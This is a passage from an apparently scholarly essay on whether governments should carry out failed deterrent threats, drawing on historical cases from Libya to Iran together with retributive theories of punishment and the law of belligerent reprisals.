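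Within days, kidnappers in Lebanon killed an American and two British hostages, apparently in revenge. Defenders of the air strike pointed to an apparent lull in Libyan attacks on Americans. On 21 December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing 270 people. A Scottish court convicted a Libyan intelligence officer in 2001, and Libya formally accepted responsibility for its officials' actions in 2003.

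The Lockerbie bombing shows that the air strike on Tripoli didn't stop Qaddafi from sponsoring terrorism altogether. It doesn't prove that the strike was useless, since Libya might have dropped other plots that nobody has heard of. We also can't be sure that Lockerbie was revenge for the strike, because Libya was already sponsoring attacks before 1986. American prosecutors allege that a Libyan, Abu Agila Mas'ud, took part in both the Berlin and Lockerbie bombings, which would be consistent with a single campaign that the strike at most interrupted.

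The strike may have changed how Libya attacked rather than how often. An attacker who expects swift retaliation has a strong reason to hide his part in the next attack, and if he succeeds, the victim may never know whom to punish. Investigators needed about three years to bring charges over Lockerbie. The response was also much slower than Reagan's. The United Nations imposed sanctions in 1992, and Libya handed over two suspects in 1999.

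### Chemical weapons in Syria

Critics of restraint cite Syria more often than any other case. President Obama said in August 2012 that there would be "enormous consequences" if the Syrian government began moving or using chemical weapons. A year and a day later, the government fired sarin, a nerve gas, into rebel districts east of Damascus, killing about 1,400 people. Obama prepared air strikes, then called them off when Syria agreed to join the treaty banning chemical weapons and hand over its stockpile for destruction.

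*Selling Schelling Short*, a reply to the sceptics about reputation, counts this as a clear success for coercion. The article argues that Bashar al-Assad's government gave up its weapons because it believed the strikes were coming. If Obama had let the matter drop, a large stockpile would have remained in the middle of a civil war.

On this account, a failed threat can still be useful to the threatener until the punishment is carried out. Obama could offer to withhold the strikes if Assad gave up the weapons. Bombing might have damaged airfields and killed officers, but it would not have removed hundreds of tonnes of chemicals. The bargain depended on Assad believing that he would otherwise be bombed, so the breach had not destroyed American credibility.

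The bargain did not end chemical attacks, however. In December 2014, international inspectors reported compelling evidence of attacks with chlorine. Witnesses had seen helicopters, which suggested that the government was responsible. Chlorine has many industrial uses, so the bargain had let Syria keep it. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Syria had evidently kept some sarin or made more.

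This time the United States did strike, three days after the attack. President Trump ordered 59 cruise missiles fired at the air base that American officials said the aircraft had come from. In June the White House warned that Assad would "pay a heavy price" for another chemical attack. In April 2018 chlorine killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus, and a week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites linked to the chemical weapons programme.

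The 2017 strike, even with an explicit warning added, did not prevent the attack on Douma. After the larger strike in 2018, no chemical attack in Syria killed nearly as many people as the one on Douma, but the strike may not be the reason. The rebels in Douma surrendered almost at once, and the government soon held all the suburbs of the capital, where it had used gas to break long sieges, so it had fewer such battles left to fight. American officials also accused it of using chlorine again in May 2019, and no strike followed.

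The quiet after 2018 is no better evidence for bombing than the earlier gaps between attacks are for restraint. More than three and a half years passed between the sarin attack of 2013 and the next confirmed mass killing with sarin, but only a year passed between the strike of 2017 and the chlorine attack on Douma. Those gaps are poor evidence for restraint, because sarin and chlorine are different weapons and the disarmament deal had removed most of the sarin.

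Critics also blamed Obama's decision for Russia's seizure of Crimea six months later. But Ukraine's pro-Russian president had just lost power, which gave Moscow a pressing reason to act regardless of Syria. *Selling Schelling Short* itself argues that reputation matters most when the same two parties expect to meet again, or when a third party faces a very similar crisis. Assad's later conduct is therefore a fairer test of the theory than Vladimir Putin's.

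### The Kuwaiti oil fires

In January 1991 the United States threatened Iraq and then did not carry out the threatened response to one breach. In a letter to Saddam Hussein, President George H. W. Bush said that the United States would not tolerate the use of chemical or biological weapons, support for terrorism, or the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields. In a passage that Lindberg quotes, the political scientist Scott Sagan points out that Iraq did the last two. It ordered terrorist attacks on American targets, and its troops set fire to more than 600 wells.

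The warning may have had no effect on Saddam, who may have had separate reasons for his decisions about chemical weapons and the oil wells. Lindberg thinks this at least as likely as the explanation that he believed the threat about chemical weapons and recognized the one about oil as a bluff. Lindberg finds that explanation hard to defend because many theorists hold that the mere possibility of nuclear retaliation is enough to deter, and that possibility covered the wells too. If Saddam did distinguish a serious threat from an empty one, he guessed wrongly, because American officials later said they had also been bluffing about chemical weapons.

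Most of the wells were burning by late February. By then the United States had been bombing for five weeks, and the Iraqi army was about to lose Kuwait. Apart from using nuclear weapons, the United States could threaten little that it wasn't already doing.

Letting the breach pass seems to have done the United States almost no harm. Dafoe and colleagues explain that the effect of an actor's conduct on its reputation depends on what observers expected. For example, if nobody thinks America's promise to defend Japan covers the disputed Senkaku islands, failing to defend them does little harm. Likewise, hardly anyone expected a nuclear strike over burning oil. When American troops invaded Iraq in 2003, Iraqis set only a handful of wells alight, though this probably had more to do with how quickly the invaders captured the oil fields and with the oil now being Iraq's own.

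Lindberg writes that Saddam was not penalised for the fires. The threatened penalty was never carried out, but Iraq did eventually pay compensation. A United Nations commission awarded Kuwait's national oil company $14.7 billion for its losses and took the money from Iraq's oil revenues. Whether or not this deterred anyone, it compensated the party that had suffered the damage, which a bombing raid could not have done.

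### Iran as punisher and as target

In April 2024 Iran tried to establish a deterrent threat by retaliating against Israel. An Israeli air strike on the Iranian consulate in Damascus on 1 April had killed two generals of the Revolutionary Guards. Iran responded with more than 300 drones and missiles, nearly all of which Israel and its partners shot down. It was Iran's first direct attack on Israel from its own soil, and the Guards' commander declared a "new equation" in which Iran would from then on answer any Israeli attack on its people or interests in the same way.

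On 31 July an explosion in Tehran killed Ismail Haniyeh, the political leader of Hamas and a guest of the Iranian government. The new threat had failed within four months. Iran waited until Israel had also killed the leader of Hezbollah, an Iranian ally, and then fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October. Later that month Israel bombed Iranian air defences and missile factories, and in June 2025 it began a 12-day war in which the United States also attacked Iran's nuclear sites.

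Iran had carried out its threat twice, and Israel attacked it more heavily each time. A punishment shows observers what the punisher can do as well as what it is willing to do. Before April 2024 Israel could only guess at the damage a direct Iranian attack would cause, but afterwards it knew it could withstand one. Iran might have fared no better by doing nothing, since Israel had been killing its officers in Syria for years without being attacked directly in response. But a government with weak forces may preserve more of its deterrent by leaving its enemies unsure how much damage it can do.

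Early in 2026 President Trump threatened Iran's government by saying that he would back Iranians protesting against it. The government crushed the protests, and at first the United States did nothing. On 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026) quotes Nadia Schadlow, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, who thought that the anger over his inaction had stayed in the back of his mind. She expected the war to strengthen American deterrence considerably, because nobody would now doubt that the country acts when it says it will.

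The war is a poor test of her prediction because it went far beyond anything the protests alone could explain, and by late March Iran was striking back in several directions. Still, some observers who had just watched the United States use a great deal of force doubted that it would use force to defend them. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian trust in US security guarantees falls from 39% to 27%* (2026), the share of Ukrainians who trusted the United States to help repel a new Russian attack fell by 12 percentage points in three months, and the pollsters linked the drop to the Iran war. Smeltz (2026), in *Transatlantic Publics Lose Confidence That Allies Will Help in Event of Attack*, describes a similar loss of confidence among NATO members, although Trump's demand for Greenland and his talk of annexing Canada had also strained relations.

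### Can deterrence be "restored"?

Lindberg argues that nobody can restore deterrence towards a party that was never deterred. This is convincing for the attackers he has in mind, who would accept the violent overthrow of their government, or being hunted down and killed, as the consequence of a nuclear attack on the United States. They would learn nothing from a punishment they had already expected and accepted.

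Other attackers go ahead because they don't believe the threat, so they learn something from being punished. A ruler who lets raiders cross a border because he expects only a protest may stop them after the first air strike. Deterrence can also fail once and then work, if the attacker's opinion of the threatener has changed in between. Lindberg's argument is therefore much weaker for border raids and chemical attacks in a civil war than for the nuclear attack he was discussing. Before punishing, a government would want to know whether its opponent doubted the threat or was willing to accept the punishment, but it often won't be able to tell.

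Lindberg maintains that other parties who feared nuclear retaliation would fear the loss of their regime just as much. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States quickly decided to overthrow the Taliban government in Afghanistan, but nuclear weapons were never part of the planning, even against fighters in remote mountains. He expects a similar response to a chemical, biological or radiological attack. The threat of overthrow has two advantages over a nuclear threat. It falls on the people who decide whether to attack, and they have more reason to believe it because carrying it out would kill fewer civilians.

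But a threat to remove a regime can fail too, as it did with Saddam in 2003, and carrying it out can lead to a long and deadly war. Lindberg, writing in 2004 after American forces had taken Kabul and Baghdad with few losses, described such victories as extraordinarily swift. The war in Iraq went on until 2011 and killed nearly 4,500 Americans. In Afghanistan, the Taliban returned to power after 20 years.

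### War-weariness

Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks wars like these can destroy the reputation they are meant to protect. His doctoral thesis, *Dovish Reputation Theory* (2022), argues that a costly war makes the public and its leaders less willing to fight another, and that foreign governments then notice the signs of weariness and lower their estimate of the country's resolve.

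Schwartz doesn't expect every use of force to have this effect. As the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, which helped to pay for the research, summarises it, a backlash is more likely under any of four conditions:

- the war aims to change another country's government instead of merely restraining its aggression abroad;
- the country fighting has few direct security interests at stake;
- the cost in lives and money is high;
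- the war ends in defeat.

He tested the argument with survey experiments on members of the public in the United States and Britain and on members of the British Parliament. He also analysed statistics on political parties' election manifestos and on militarised disputes between states, and did case studies of the First World War and the first Iraq war. He found that fighting one war can reduce a state's resolve in the next, and that observers judge a state to be less resolved if it shows signs of weariness. This loss can equal or exceed what the state gained by not backing down.

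He also found that backing down damages a reputation for resolve, other things being equal, which agrees with Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's statistics on disputes. His results therefore don't support the sceptics who think past actions are irrelevant. They imply that a government should weigh the loss from backing down against the loss from fighting, which is harder to foresee because it depends on how long the fighting lasts and how it ends.

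After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Somalia in October 1993, President Clinton sent reinforcements and promised to bring the troops home within six months. He said that leaving under fire would make it "open season on Americans". The stakes were small, and his attempt to avoid looking weak lasted only as long as the public would tolerate it.

Obama's red line may be another example. *Selling Schelling Short* suggests that he was reluctant to enter the Syrian war because the United States had just spent nearly a decade fighting in Iraq. If so, a war to remove one government made it harder to carry out a later threat. Strikes like those on Libya in 1986 and Syria in 2018 carry much less of this risk, because they were over within hours and were not meant to remove anyone from power. Lindberg recommends overthrowing the regime to keep others afraid, but this meets Schwartz's first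 condition by definition and often meets the third.

By the same reasoning, the war with Iran could reduce American resolve instead of demonstrating it. Polls in the war's first month already showed fairly strong opposition among Americans, though the foundation cautioned then that it was too early to judge the effect on the country's reputation.

### Bullying

Punishment can also backfire by making the opponent more determined. *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (Huth, 1988) examined 58 cases in which one state tried to stop another from attacking a third country. Deterrence failed more often when the defender had either backed down or refused to compromise in an earlier confrontation with the same attacker. Defenders did best when they matched the attacker's firmness or concessions with their own.

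Nasser's behaviour after the Gaza raid suggests how bullying might lead to later challenges. A leader whose army has been humiliated once may fear losing his position if he gives way again, so the punishment makes keeping the peace riskier for him. For a government whose threat has failed, the finding favours a reprisal about as severe as the offence over one meant to be remembered.

The 58 cases are weak evidence because scholars disagree about what happened in them. Fearon (2002) recalls that Huth and Bruce Russett counted deterrence as successful in 34 of the 58. Their critics Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only 10 of the cases as examples of the kind of deterrence in question. Signorino and Tarar (2006) contradicted many of Huth's results and found that many factors in deterrence raise the risk of war at some levels and lower it at others.

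Studies of this type also tended to put states that had handled an earlier confrontation well in the same group as states that had never had one. Two states with a past confrontation are more likely to be enemies, so deterrence between them may fail more often whatever the defender did last time. This grouping could make both backing down and bullying look harmful even if neither was.

### What restraint does to allies' confidence

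Leaders who want to carry out a threat often say that their allies are watching. Sukin, Herzog and Lanoszka (2025), in *Winning Hearts and Minds*, surveyed people in 24 countries on six continents about how the United States had tried to reassure its friends after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Respondents around the world were reassured by American restraint, above all by the decision not to fight Russia directly, although most scholars would expect displays of resolve to be the most reassuring. Reactions depended partly on people's existing beliefs about the use of force and partly on their country's position in world politics.

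Their answer is understandable, because a war between nuclear powers would have endangered many of them. An ally wants its protector to defend it, but not necessarily to fight everywhere else. A related experiment, *Credibility in crises* (2024), asked respondents to compare military deployments, summits, economic sanctions and public promises of support. They favoured sanctions and public statements, which strategists tend to dismiss as weak or as cheap talk, partly because these help keep a crisis from escalating.

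The evidence has limits. Peace Research Center Prague's *How did the U.S. reassure the public during the Russo-Ukrainian war?* reports 27,250 respondents and describes its main survey as observational, so the survey did not experimentally vary how boldly the United States acted. The respondents were also ordinary citizens, and their defence ministries may have judged the matter differently.

More importantly, the United States did not break a threat by showing restraint in Ukraine. Before the invasion, President Biden said he would not send American troops to fight there. He threatened Russia with severe economic sanctions, and imposed them when Russia invaded anyway. The respondents were therefore judging a government that had carried out its failed threat and had taken care not to threaten anything worse.

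## Can the attacker's guilt justify the punishment?

The record of air strikes and border raids gives a government little assurance that punishing one attacker will prevent the next attack. The government may reply that people who start wars or blow up aircraft deserve to suffer for it, whether or not that prevents another attack. This reply is based on a theory called retributivism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014), the idea of retribution goes back to the compensation that members of one tribe had to pay to keep the peace after harming members of another. Modern retributivists think wrongdoers deserve punishment, which may leave the victims no better off.

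Positive retributivists hold that guilt is itself a reason to punish, while negative retributivists hold only that wrongdoers lose their right not to be punished. Negative retributivists therefore forbid punishing the innocent, but think the reason for punishing the guilty has to come from some other good, such as deterrence. If bombing an empty depot after a failed threat would deter nobody and disable nothing, a negative retributivist has no reason to bomb it, however guilty the neighbour is.

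The encyclopedia illustrates the positive view with a judge sentencing a rapist who is now too ill to attack anyone again and has enough money to live without crime. The judge could send him to a tropical island, on condition that he regularly poses for films in prison clothes. The public would see the films, believe he was suffering, and be deterred. Many people still feel he ought to get something worse. A government could examine its own motives in the same way, by asking whether it would still want to drop the bombs if it could fake an air strike well enough to fool every future attacker.

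### Kant's last murderer

The most famous example of punishment without any future benefit comes from Immanuel Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), in a passage that Duindam's *How can punishment be justified?* reprints. The people of an island decide to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. Kant says they must first execute the last murderer in their prison, so that he gets what his deeds deserve and they don't share in his guilt. The execution can't deter anyone on the island, because soon nobody will live there.

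Kavka's nation N is in a similar position because it has almost nothing left to defend, so if desert can ever justify carrying out a failed threat, it should do so here. But Kant's murderer is already in prison, and the islanders can execute him without hurting anybody else. Kant also sets conditions that a missile strike would not meet. A court, "not your private judgment," must apply the law of retribution, and it must first find the person punishable. Even a murderer's execution must be free of mistreatment. Duindam adds that Kant ruled out punishing anyone from hatred and considered forgiveness a duty, though not one that requires people to let others violate their rights.

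Few retributivists today think the duty to punish is as strict as Kant thought it was. Retributivists now generally accept that a court may sometimes give a lighter sentence than the crime deserves, for example in a plea bargain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, punishing someone too little does not seem to wrong anyone in particular, whereas punishing someone too much wrongs that person, much as punishing an innocent person does. A government that is unsure what an attacker deserves therefore has a retributive reason to risk punishing too little rather than too much.

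Some philosophers reject retributivism. H. L. A. Hart found it mysterious that two evils, wickedness and suffering, could combine to make something good. Even if retributivists are right and whoever ordered an attack deserves to suffer, it isn't clear that any punishment a government is likely to threaten would be the one that person deserves.

### What a deserved punishment requires

The person punished must have been responsible for the wrong and, on most accounts, must be able to understand the punishment as condemnation of it. The punishment must be proportionate to the wrong, and whoever inflicts it must be entitled to do so.

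A threat large enough to deter an attack may be disproportionate, and therefore unjust to carry out. Suppose raiders gain $1 million from each raid and expect the victim to catch them one time in twenty. To deter them, the threatened penalty must cost them more than $20 million. But the raiders don't deserve a harsher penalty merely because they are hard to catch. In *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (1999), Claire Finkelstein thinks a military commander may threaten an enemy with disproportionate retaliation even though carrying it out would not ordinarily be permissible.

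As for who may punish, Duindam imagines a man who learns that his neighbour has robbed a shop and locks him in the basement. The robber may deserve to be locked up, but the man has no right to do it. States often have no court with power over both sides, so a victim state might claim the right to punish that Hobbes and Locke gave to injured people where no government exists. It would then also decide who was guilty and how severe the penalty should be, just after an attack had killed its citizens.

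A nuclear strike on a city would punish innocent people, so it fails the condition of guilt whether or not it meets the others. Kavka describes a defender who wants revenge on one offender and doesn't care what happens to the rest of the offender's group. Destroying the group might be rational for such a defender, but it would be wrong, because morality doesn't allow us to seriously harm innocent people for revenge. Tod Lindberg objects to nuclear punishment for the same reason in his chapter of Sokolski.

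A strike on the leaders who gave the order is much easier to justify as punishment. If the government has identified them correctly, they are guilty, and death is not obviously a disproportionate punishment for killing thousands of people. Lindberg would rather have weapons that kill "precisely those whom we need to kill, and no others". But the leaders get no hearing, and intelligence about who ordered an attack may be wrong. American aircraft struck Tripoli within ten days of the 1986 Berlin bombing, but no court convicted anyone of the bombing until 2001.

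A trial comes closest to meeting all the conditions. Unlike a bombing raid, it can separate those who gave the order from those who knew nothing about it, and fit the sentence to each person's part. The Nuremberg trials of 1945–46, for example, acquitted three of the leading Germans accused. All the judges came from the victorious powers, however, so the right to punish was open to dispute even there. Arrest is the greater difficulty, and the Allies could try German leaders only because they had occupied Germany. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children, but it has no means of arresting him in Moscow.

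Even a successful trial would rarely carry out the original threat. If a government threatens to destroy an attacker's cities and then imprisons six of the attacker's leaders, it has punished the guilty without carrying out its threat. The leaders' guilt gives the government a reason to punish them, which is different from what it threatened to do.

### Do the people share their government's guilt?

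Someone defending a strike on a city may deny that its people are innocent, because they elected the government or put up with it, and their taxes paid for its missiles. Lindberg observes that holding populations accountable for their rulers would go against a century of efforts to distinguish civilians from soldiers. This shows that the idea is out of favour, but the argument for it still needs an answer.

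The simplest answer is that every large city contains many thousands of children. Most of the adults can't have approved the attack either, because in Kavka's story it was a surprise attack that almost nobody in the attacking country could have known about. A voter who supported a belligerent government may deserve some blame, but paying taxes to a government that later commits mass murder is a much smaller wrong than ordering the murder. In 2002 Osama bin Laden defended killing American civilians by arguing that they elected their government and financed its wars. Anyone who uses this argument to justify destroying enemy cities has to explain why it doesn't also justify destroying their own.

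Perhaps the guilty party is the state itself, rather than the people in it. Philosophers disagree about whether a state can deserve punishment, but it can certainly be liable for damage. Iraq used its oil revenues to compensate Kuwait's oil company, so Iraqis who had opposed the invasion bore part of the cost. This seems tolerable because people can help pay a debt without having done anything wrong, and because nobody has to die for it. Punishment is harder to spread over a population, because a bomb can't hurt a state without hurting particular people, most of whom have done nothing to deserve it.

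### Civilian deaths as a side effect

Alternatively, the government can admit that the civilians are innocent but say that it is punishing only the leaders and that the civilian deaths are a side effect. Retributivists do make this distinction. When a court sends a father to prison, his children suffer, but the court isn't punishing them.

Governments can easily abuse this defence, so we need a way to tell whether deaths are a side effect. Kavka discusses the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's comparison of two imaginary defence systems. One can deflect half of all incoming missiles, but only back to where they came from. The other can deflect them to any target, and its owner has chosen the enemy's cities. If the enemy's launch sites are near its cities, both systems may kill the same number of people. But suppose the enemy moves its launch sites into the desert. The owner of the first system,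 as Dworkin conceives him, would accept a weaker deterrent and wouldn't try to put the civilians back in danger. The owner of the second would keep aiming at cities. We can similarly ask a government that plans to bomb a capital whether it would still do so if the enemy's leaders had moved to a remote bunker.

British nuclear planning in the last decade of the Cold War would have had trouble passing this test. In *Is Nuclear Deterrence Ethical and Legal?* (2024), Lawrence Freedman describes how Michael Quinlan, a devout Catholic and the main thinker behind British nuclear policy, tried to reconcile the policy with his faith. Britain shifted its declared aim from Soviet cities to the "sources of Soviet state power", but the location of those targets meant that an attack would still have killed large numbers of Russians. Quinlan also believed that deterrence depended on virtually unlimited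 destruction, so he could hardly say that the deaths were of no use to the plan.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, met the same difficulty after he and a colleague proposed that the United States use nuclear weapons only against targets that conventional weapons could not destroy, and then use the smallest one that would destroy the target. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, Sagan (2023) reports that a critic told him privately that less collateral damage would mean less deterrence. Sagan replies that if a government uses the damage to deter, the damage is no longer collateral and the attack is illegal.

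Even civilian deaths that a government regrets need a justification, and the fact that the attacker deserves punishment is a weak one. No court would blow up a block of flats to execute a murderer who lived there, however much he deserved to die. If a strike on a headquarters would stop a second wave of missiles, it might well be right to accept some civilian deaths. But the justification would then be that the strike defends the people the second wave would kill, and it would apply equally if the enemy commander were a conscript acting under duress.

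### From the right to threaten to the right to punish

The American philosophers Warren Quinn and Daniel Farrell both tried to justify punishment without relying on desert, starting from self-defence. Their arguments might show that a government is permitted to punish even if nobody's suffering is good in itself.

Quinn (1985) argues in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* that punishment is fundamentally a practice of self-protective threats. On this view, people have a right to protect themselves by threatening anyone who might attack them. If making the threat didn't violate the attacker's rights, then punishing the attacker doesn't either.

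The second step is the controversial one. Quinn supports it with an imaginary machine, which Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, calls an "auto-retaliator". The machine would identify anyone who committed a crime against you and harm that person automatically. Quinn thinks you would be entitled to switch it on, since it protects you and anyone can avoid the harm by leaving you alone. He argues that setting up a system of punishment is morally equivalent to switching on the machine, so it is permissible too.

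Cogley objects that the machine leaves out a decision. Once it is running, nobody has to choose whether to harm the offender, and the person who switched it on merely foresees the harm. A judge has to choose, and so does a government whose threat has just failed. By then, the threat can no longer achieve the benefit that justified making it. Finkelstein's commander is also a problem for Quinn, because the commander is permitted to make a threat but not to carry it out. Quinn's argument is more convincing for moderate penalties that a court would impose anyway than for threats designed to terrify.

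In *Deterrence and the Just Distribution of Harm* (1995), Farrell starts from the principle that if someone knowingly does wrong and thereby creates a situation in which either he or an innocent person must suffer, it is fair to make him suffer, within limits of proportion. This principle explains why you may injure a mugger to save yourself. Retributivists would harm the mugger because he has done wrong, whereas Farrell would harm him because someone is going to get hurt and the mugger is to blame for that.

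It is less obvious how the principle applies once the attack is over. Cogley, who defends a similar principle, gives an example in which Chris robs Kari. Other people may conclude that robbing Kari is safe, so Chris has left her in more danger. If harming him now would remove that danger, she may be entitled to do it, provided that the harm is in proportion to the danger and she has no harmless way to escape it.

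This is the best moral defence of punishing for the sake of reputation. A government that lets a raid pass may face more raids, and it seems fair that the raiders should bear the harm involved in preventing them. But the defence depends on evidence that observers expect a government that lets one raid pass to let others pass too. If Press is right that they look at power and interests instead, the first raid has not made others more likely, and the government has no extra danger to shift onto anyone. The government also may not bomb the raiders if posting guards would protect the border just as well.

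Farrell's principle also makes the original threat less important than one might expect. Farrell says in a note that the principle can justify making an example of a wrongdoer whom nobody had threatened. A warning makes the attacker's choice better informed, but it doesn't make a punishment fair if the punishment is too severe or falls on the wrong person.

Neither argument supports killing bystanders. Quinn's attacker could have avoided the harm by not attacking, but a child in the enemy capital had no such choice. Farrell admits that no real retaliation device would harm only wrongdoers. Its owner would have to justify the harm it did to others, and the fear and risk they endured while it was switched on. Farrell leaves that problem for another occasion.

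The philosopher David Boonin pressed the same point against theories of this kind. In his example, a state punishes offenders' children as well as the offenders, and this deters enough crime to save five innocent people for each child harmed. The aim of protecting the innocent would seem to justify the policy. Cogley replies that the principle permits people to shift harm only onto those who are to blame for it, not to reduce total harm by whatever means work best. The reply is sound, but it means that a government can't use the principle to defend an attack on a city, even if the attack would prevent several others.

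### Harming some people to warn others

A government that punishes to impress observers harms some people in order to influence others. This moral objection to the argument from reputation is especially strong when the targets are cities. Farrell's *The Justification of Deterrent Violence* (1990) deliberately defines deterrent violence to include such cases, since the person who suffers need not be the one whose behaviour the violence is meant to change.

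Critics of nuclear deterrence raised the objection during the Cold War. Doyle (2010), in *Reviving Nuclear Ethics*, summarises their argument that threatening cities turns the residents into hostages. People would probably drive more carefully if every car had a baby strapped to its bumper, but we would never do that. Nor would we try to end a feud between two clans by letting each side's marksmen aim at the other side's children.

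Kavka's partial answer is that we often expose innocent people to risk for the sake of others. We allow cars although they kill pedestrians, and quarantine people who have caught an infection through no fault of their own. If a threat is very likely to prevent a terrible attack, the small risk it creates for enemy civilians may be acceptable. But this defends only making the threat. Once the threat has failed, the government is deciding whether to kill those civilians rather than whether to expose them to a small risk of death.

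Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, reports that Quinn would not justify punishing even a guilty aggressor solely because it deters others, since he thought this would be using the aggressor as a means. Otsuka disagrees, and if Farrell's principle is right, so should we, at least when the aggressor's crime has encouraged those others. He then suffers for a danger that he created. Quinn's objection is much stronger when the crime has encouraged nobody and the government punishes the aggressor only because he is a convenient example.

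Retaliation meant to send a message can easily kill people who are not guilty of the attack. In an American war game that Sagan describes, held while Obama was president, Russia fired one nuclear missile at a NATO air base in the Baltic states. One group of officials ordered a conventional strike on Russian forces. Another preferred to use nuclear weapons against military targets in Belarus, which had taken no part in the attack. Hitting Belarus would presumably have shown resolve with less risk of a direct nuclear exchange with Russia, but the people killed there would have died to influence decisions in Moscow. In an example that Cogley borrows from Deirdre Golash, you may not kill the murderer Charles Manson merely to distract his cellmate, who is threatening you. The soldiers in Belarus would have had an even stronger complaint than Manson, because he was guilty of murder and they had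 no part in the attack.

Someone who judges acts only by their results will not accept an absolute ban on harming the innocent. Several philosophers who do believe in strict moral rules, including Robert Nozick and Michael Walzer, also allow that preventing a catastrophe might require exceptions. But a government using this exception after a failed threat would need good evidence that killing innocent people would save many more. The studies of reputation don't provide that evidence. The deaths would be certain, but the findings conflict on whether observers learn anything from such punishments.

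### Reprisals in the law of war

The same problem arises in the law of war. A belligerent reprisal is an act that would normally violate that law, but which one side commits to make its enemy stop violating it. Under the traditional rules, a government may carry out a reprisal only after a serious violation, when warnings and other remedies have failed. The highest authorities must make the decision, the reprisal must be in proportion to the enemy's violation, and it must end once the enemy complies. Neither revenge nor deterring a third country from starting its own war is a lawful purpose.

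In the summer of 1944, German forces in France were shooting captured members of the Resistance, whom they refused to treat as soldiers. After the Germans had shot 80, the Resistance announced that it would execute 80 German prisoners. The Red Cross obtained a delay of several days while it asked the Germans to promise to treat partisans as prisoners of war. The Germans made no such promise, and the Resistance shot 80 prisoners at Annecy, in the Alps. The reprisal may have worked, since the Germans apparently shot no more partisans there, but they were already in retreat. It had a lawful purpose and followed a warning. However, as far as is known, the men executed had not shot any prisoners themselves, and a 1929 treaty had already forbidden reprisals against prisoners of war.

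The Geneva Conventions of 1949 extended this protection to the wounded and to civilians in enemy hands, such as the inhabitants of occupied territory, but not to civilians living in the enemy's own cities. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, covered them too. Its Article 51(6) forbids attacks on civilians "by way of reprisals", and the articles that follow protect things such as homes, crops and dams.

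More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but some have reserved their position. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it declared that if an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, it would consider itself entitled to take measures that the protocol otherwise prohibits. It would take them only to make the enemy stop, and only after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government. Germany, Italy and Egypt made vaguer statements about responding to violations by any means that international law permits.

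The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and India, Pakistan and Israel have not joined. In 1987 the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, objected that the ban on reprisals would remove a significant deterrent that protects civilians. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided in 2000 that the ban binds every state, whether or not it has joined the protocol. However, the Red Cross's study of customary law, published in 2005, found too much contrary practice to reach the same conclusion.

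The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, could have settled the matter in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. It concluded that using or threatening to use them would generally be illegal, but that it could not say definitively whether this was so when a state's survival was at stake. Freedman calls the opinion "not very helpful". The court also declined to rule on belligerent reprisals, except to observe that any right to them would be subject to proportionality.

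The court did say that armed reprisals in peacetime are considered unlawful. The government that wants to bomb an empty depot after a border raid is not at war, and the raid is over, so it can't lawfully bomb the depot just because the raiders deserve it or because other governments are watching. It would have to claim self-defence, which means arguing that more attacks are coming. President Reagan promised terrorists retribution in 1981, but when he bombed Libya five years later he cited the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter.

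The law of belligerent reprisals doesn't help nation N either. If the enemy has already launched everything, there are no further violations for a reprisal to stop. If it has kept some missiles back, N could argue that hitting one city would save others. The enemy's guilt would prompt such a strike, but the purpose would be to win better terms in the present war.

Some American strategists nevertheless rely on reprisals to justify nuclear deterrence. In 2013 the United States announced that its nuclear plans would respect the law of war and that it would not intentionally target civilians. Sagan wants it to add that it will not target them "by way of belligerent reprisal", because otherwise the doctrine of reprisal could serve as an exception to the promise. He points out that when North Vietnam tortured American prisoners, few people thought the United States was permitted to torture North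 Vietnamese prisoners in return. He sees no reason for the rule to be different for killing millions of people.

Sagan also thinks that lawful threats would deter better. An enemy may dismiss a threat to destroy its cities as a bluff. According to Lindberg, it has a further reason to do so because an order to kill civilians on such a scale might be unlawful, and officers would then not be bound to obey it. Dictators may care little about their people, but in Sagan's view they care about their armies, their hold on power and their own lives, so he would threaten those instead. He accepts that leaders who fear being killed in a first strike may become more dangerous in a crisis.

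Freedman is not convinced that this would make deterrence safer. He agrees that if deterrence fails completely, restraint would be better than adding to the slaughter. But he worries that the more governments talk beforehand about limited and lawful nuclear strikes, the less frightening nuclear war will seem. He also doubts that leaders who had just lived through a nuclear attack would think about international law. He expects them either to retaliate massively out of anger or to be too stunned to respond.

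## Does the wish for revenge make a threat believable?

People sometimes punish because they want revenge, and this may make their threats easier to believe. An attacker who expects a government to retaliate out of anger has a reason to hold back, whether or not the retaliation would be justified. The wish for revenge could therefore deter an attacker when concern for reputation can't, as in an all-out nuclear war.

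### Anger as a commitment

The American economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank developed this idea in the 1980s. The title of Hirshleifer's paper, *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, sums it up. Collins (2012) writes in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that Frank regards emotions as commitment devices. Someone calculating calmly would often decide that punishing a cheat wasn't worth it. An angry person punishes the cheat anyway, and people who know he has a temper are less likely to cheat him.

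Suppose a government faces the last border raid anyone will attempt. An air strike in reply would cost $8 million and prevent nothing, so a calculating government would let the raid pass, and if the raiders knew that, they would attack. But suppose the prime minister hates the raiders so much that she would spend $9 million to see them bombed. She will order the strike if they attack, and if the raiders know that, they will stay at home. The government then spends nothing, and its threat is believable even though there are no future challengers to deter.

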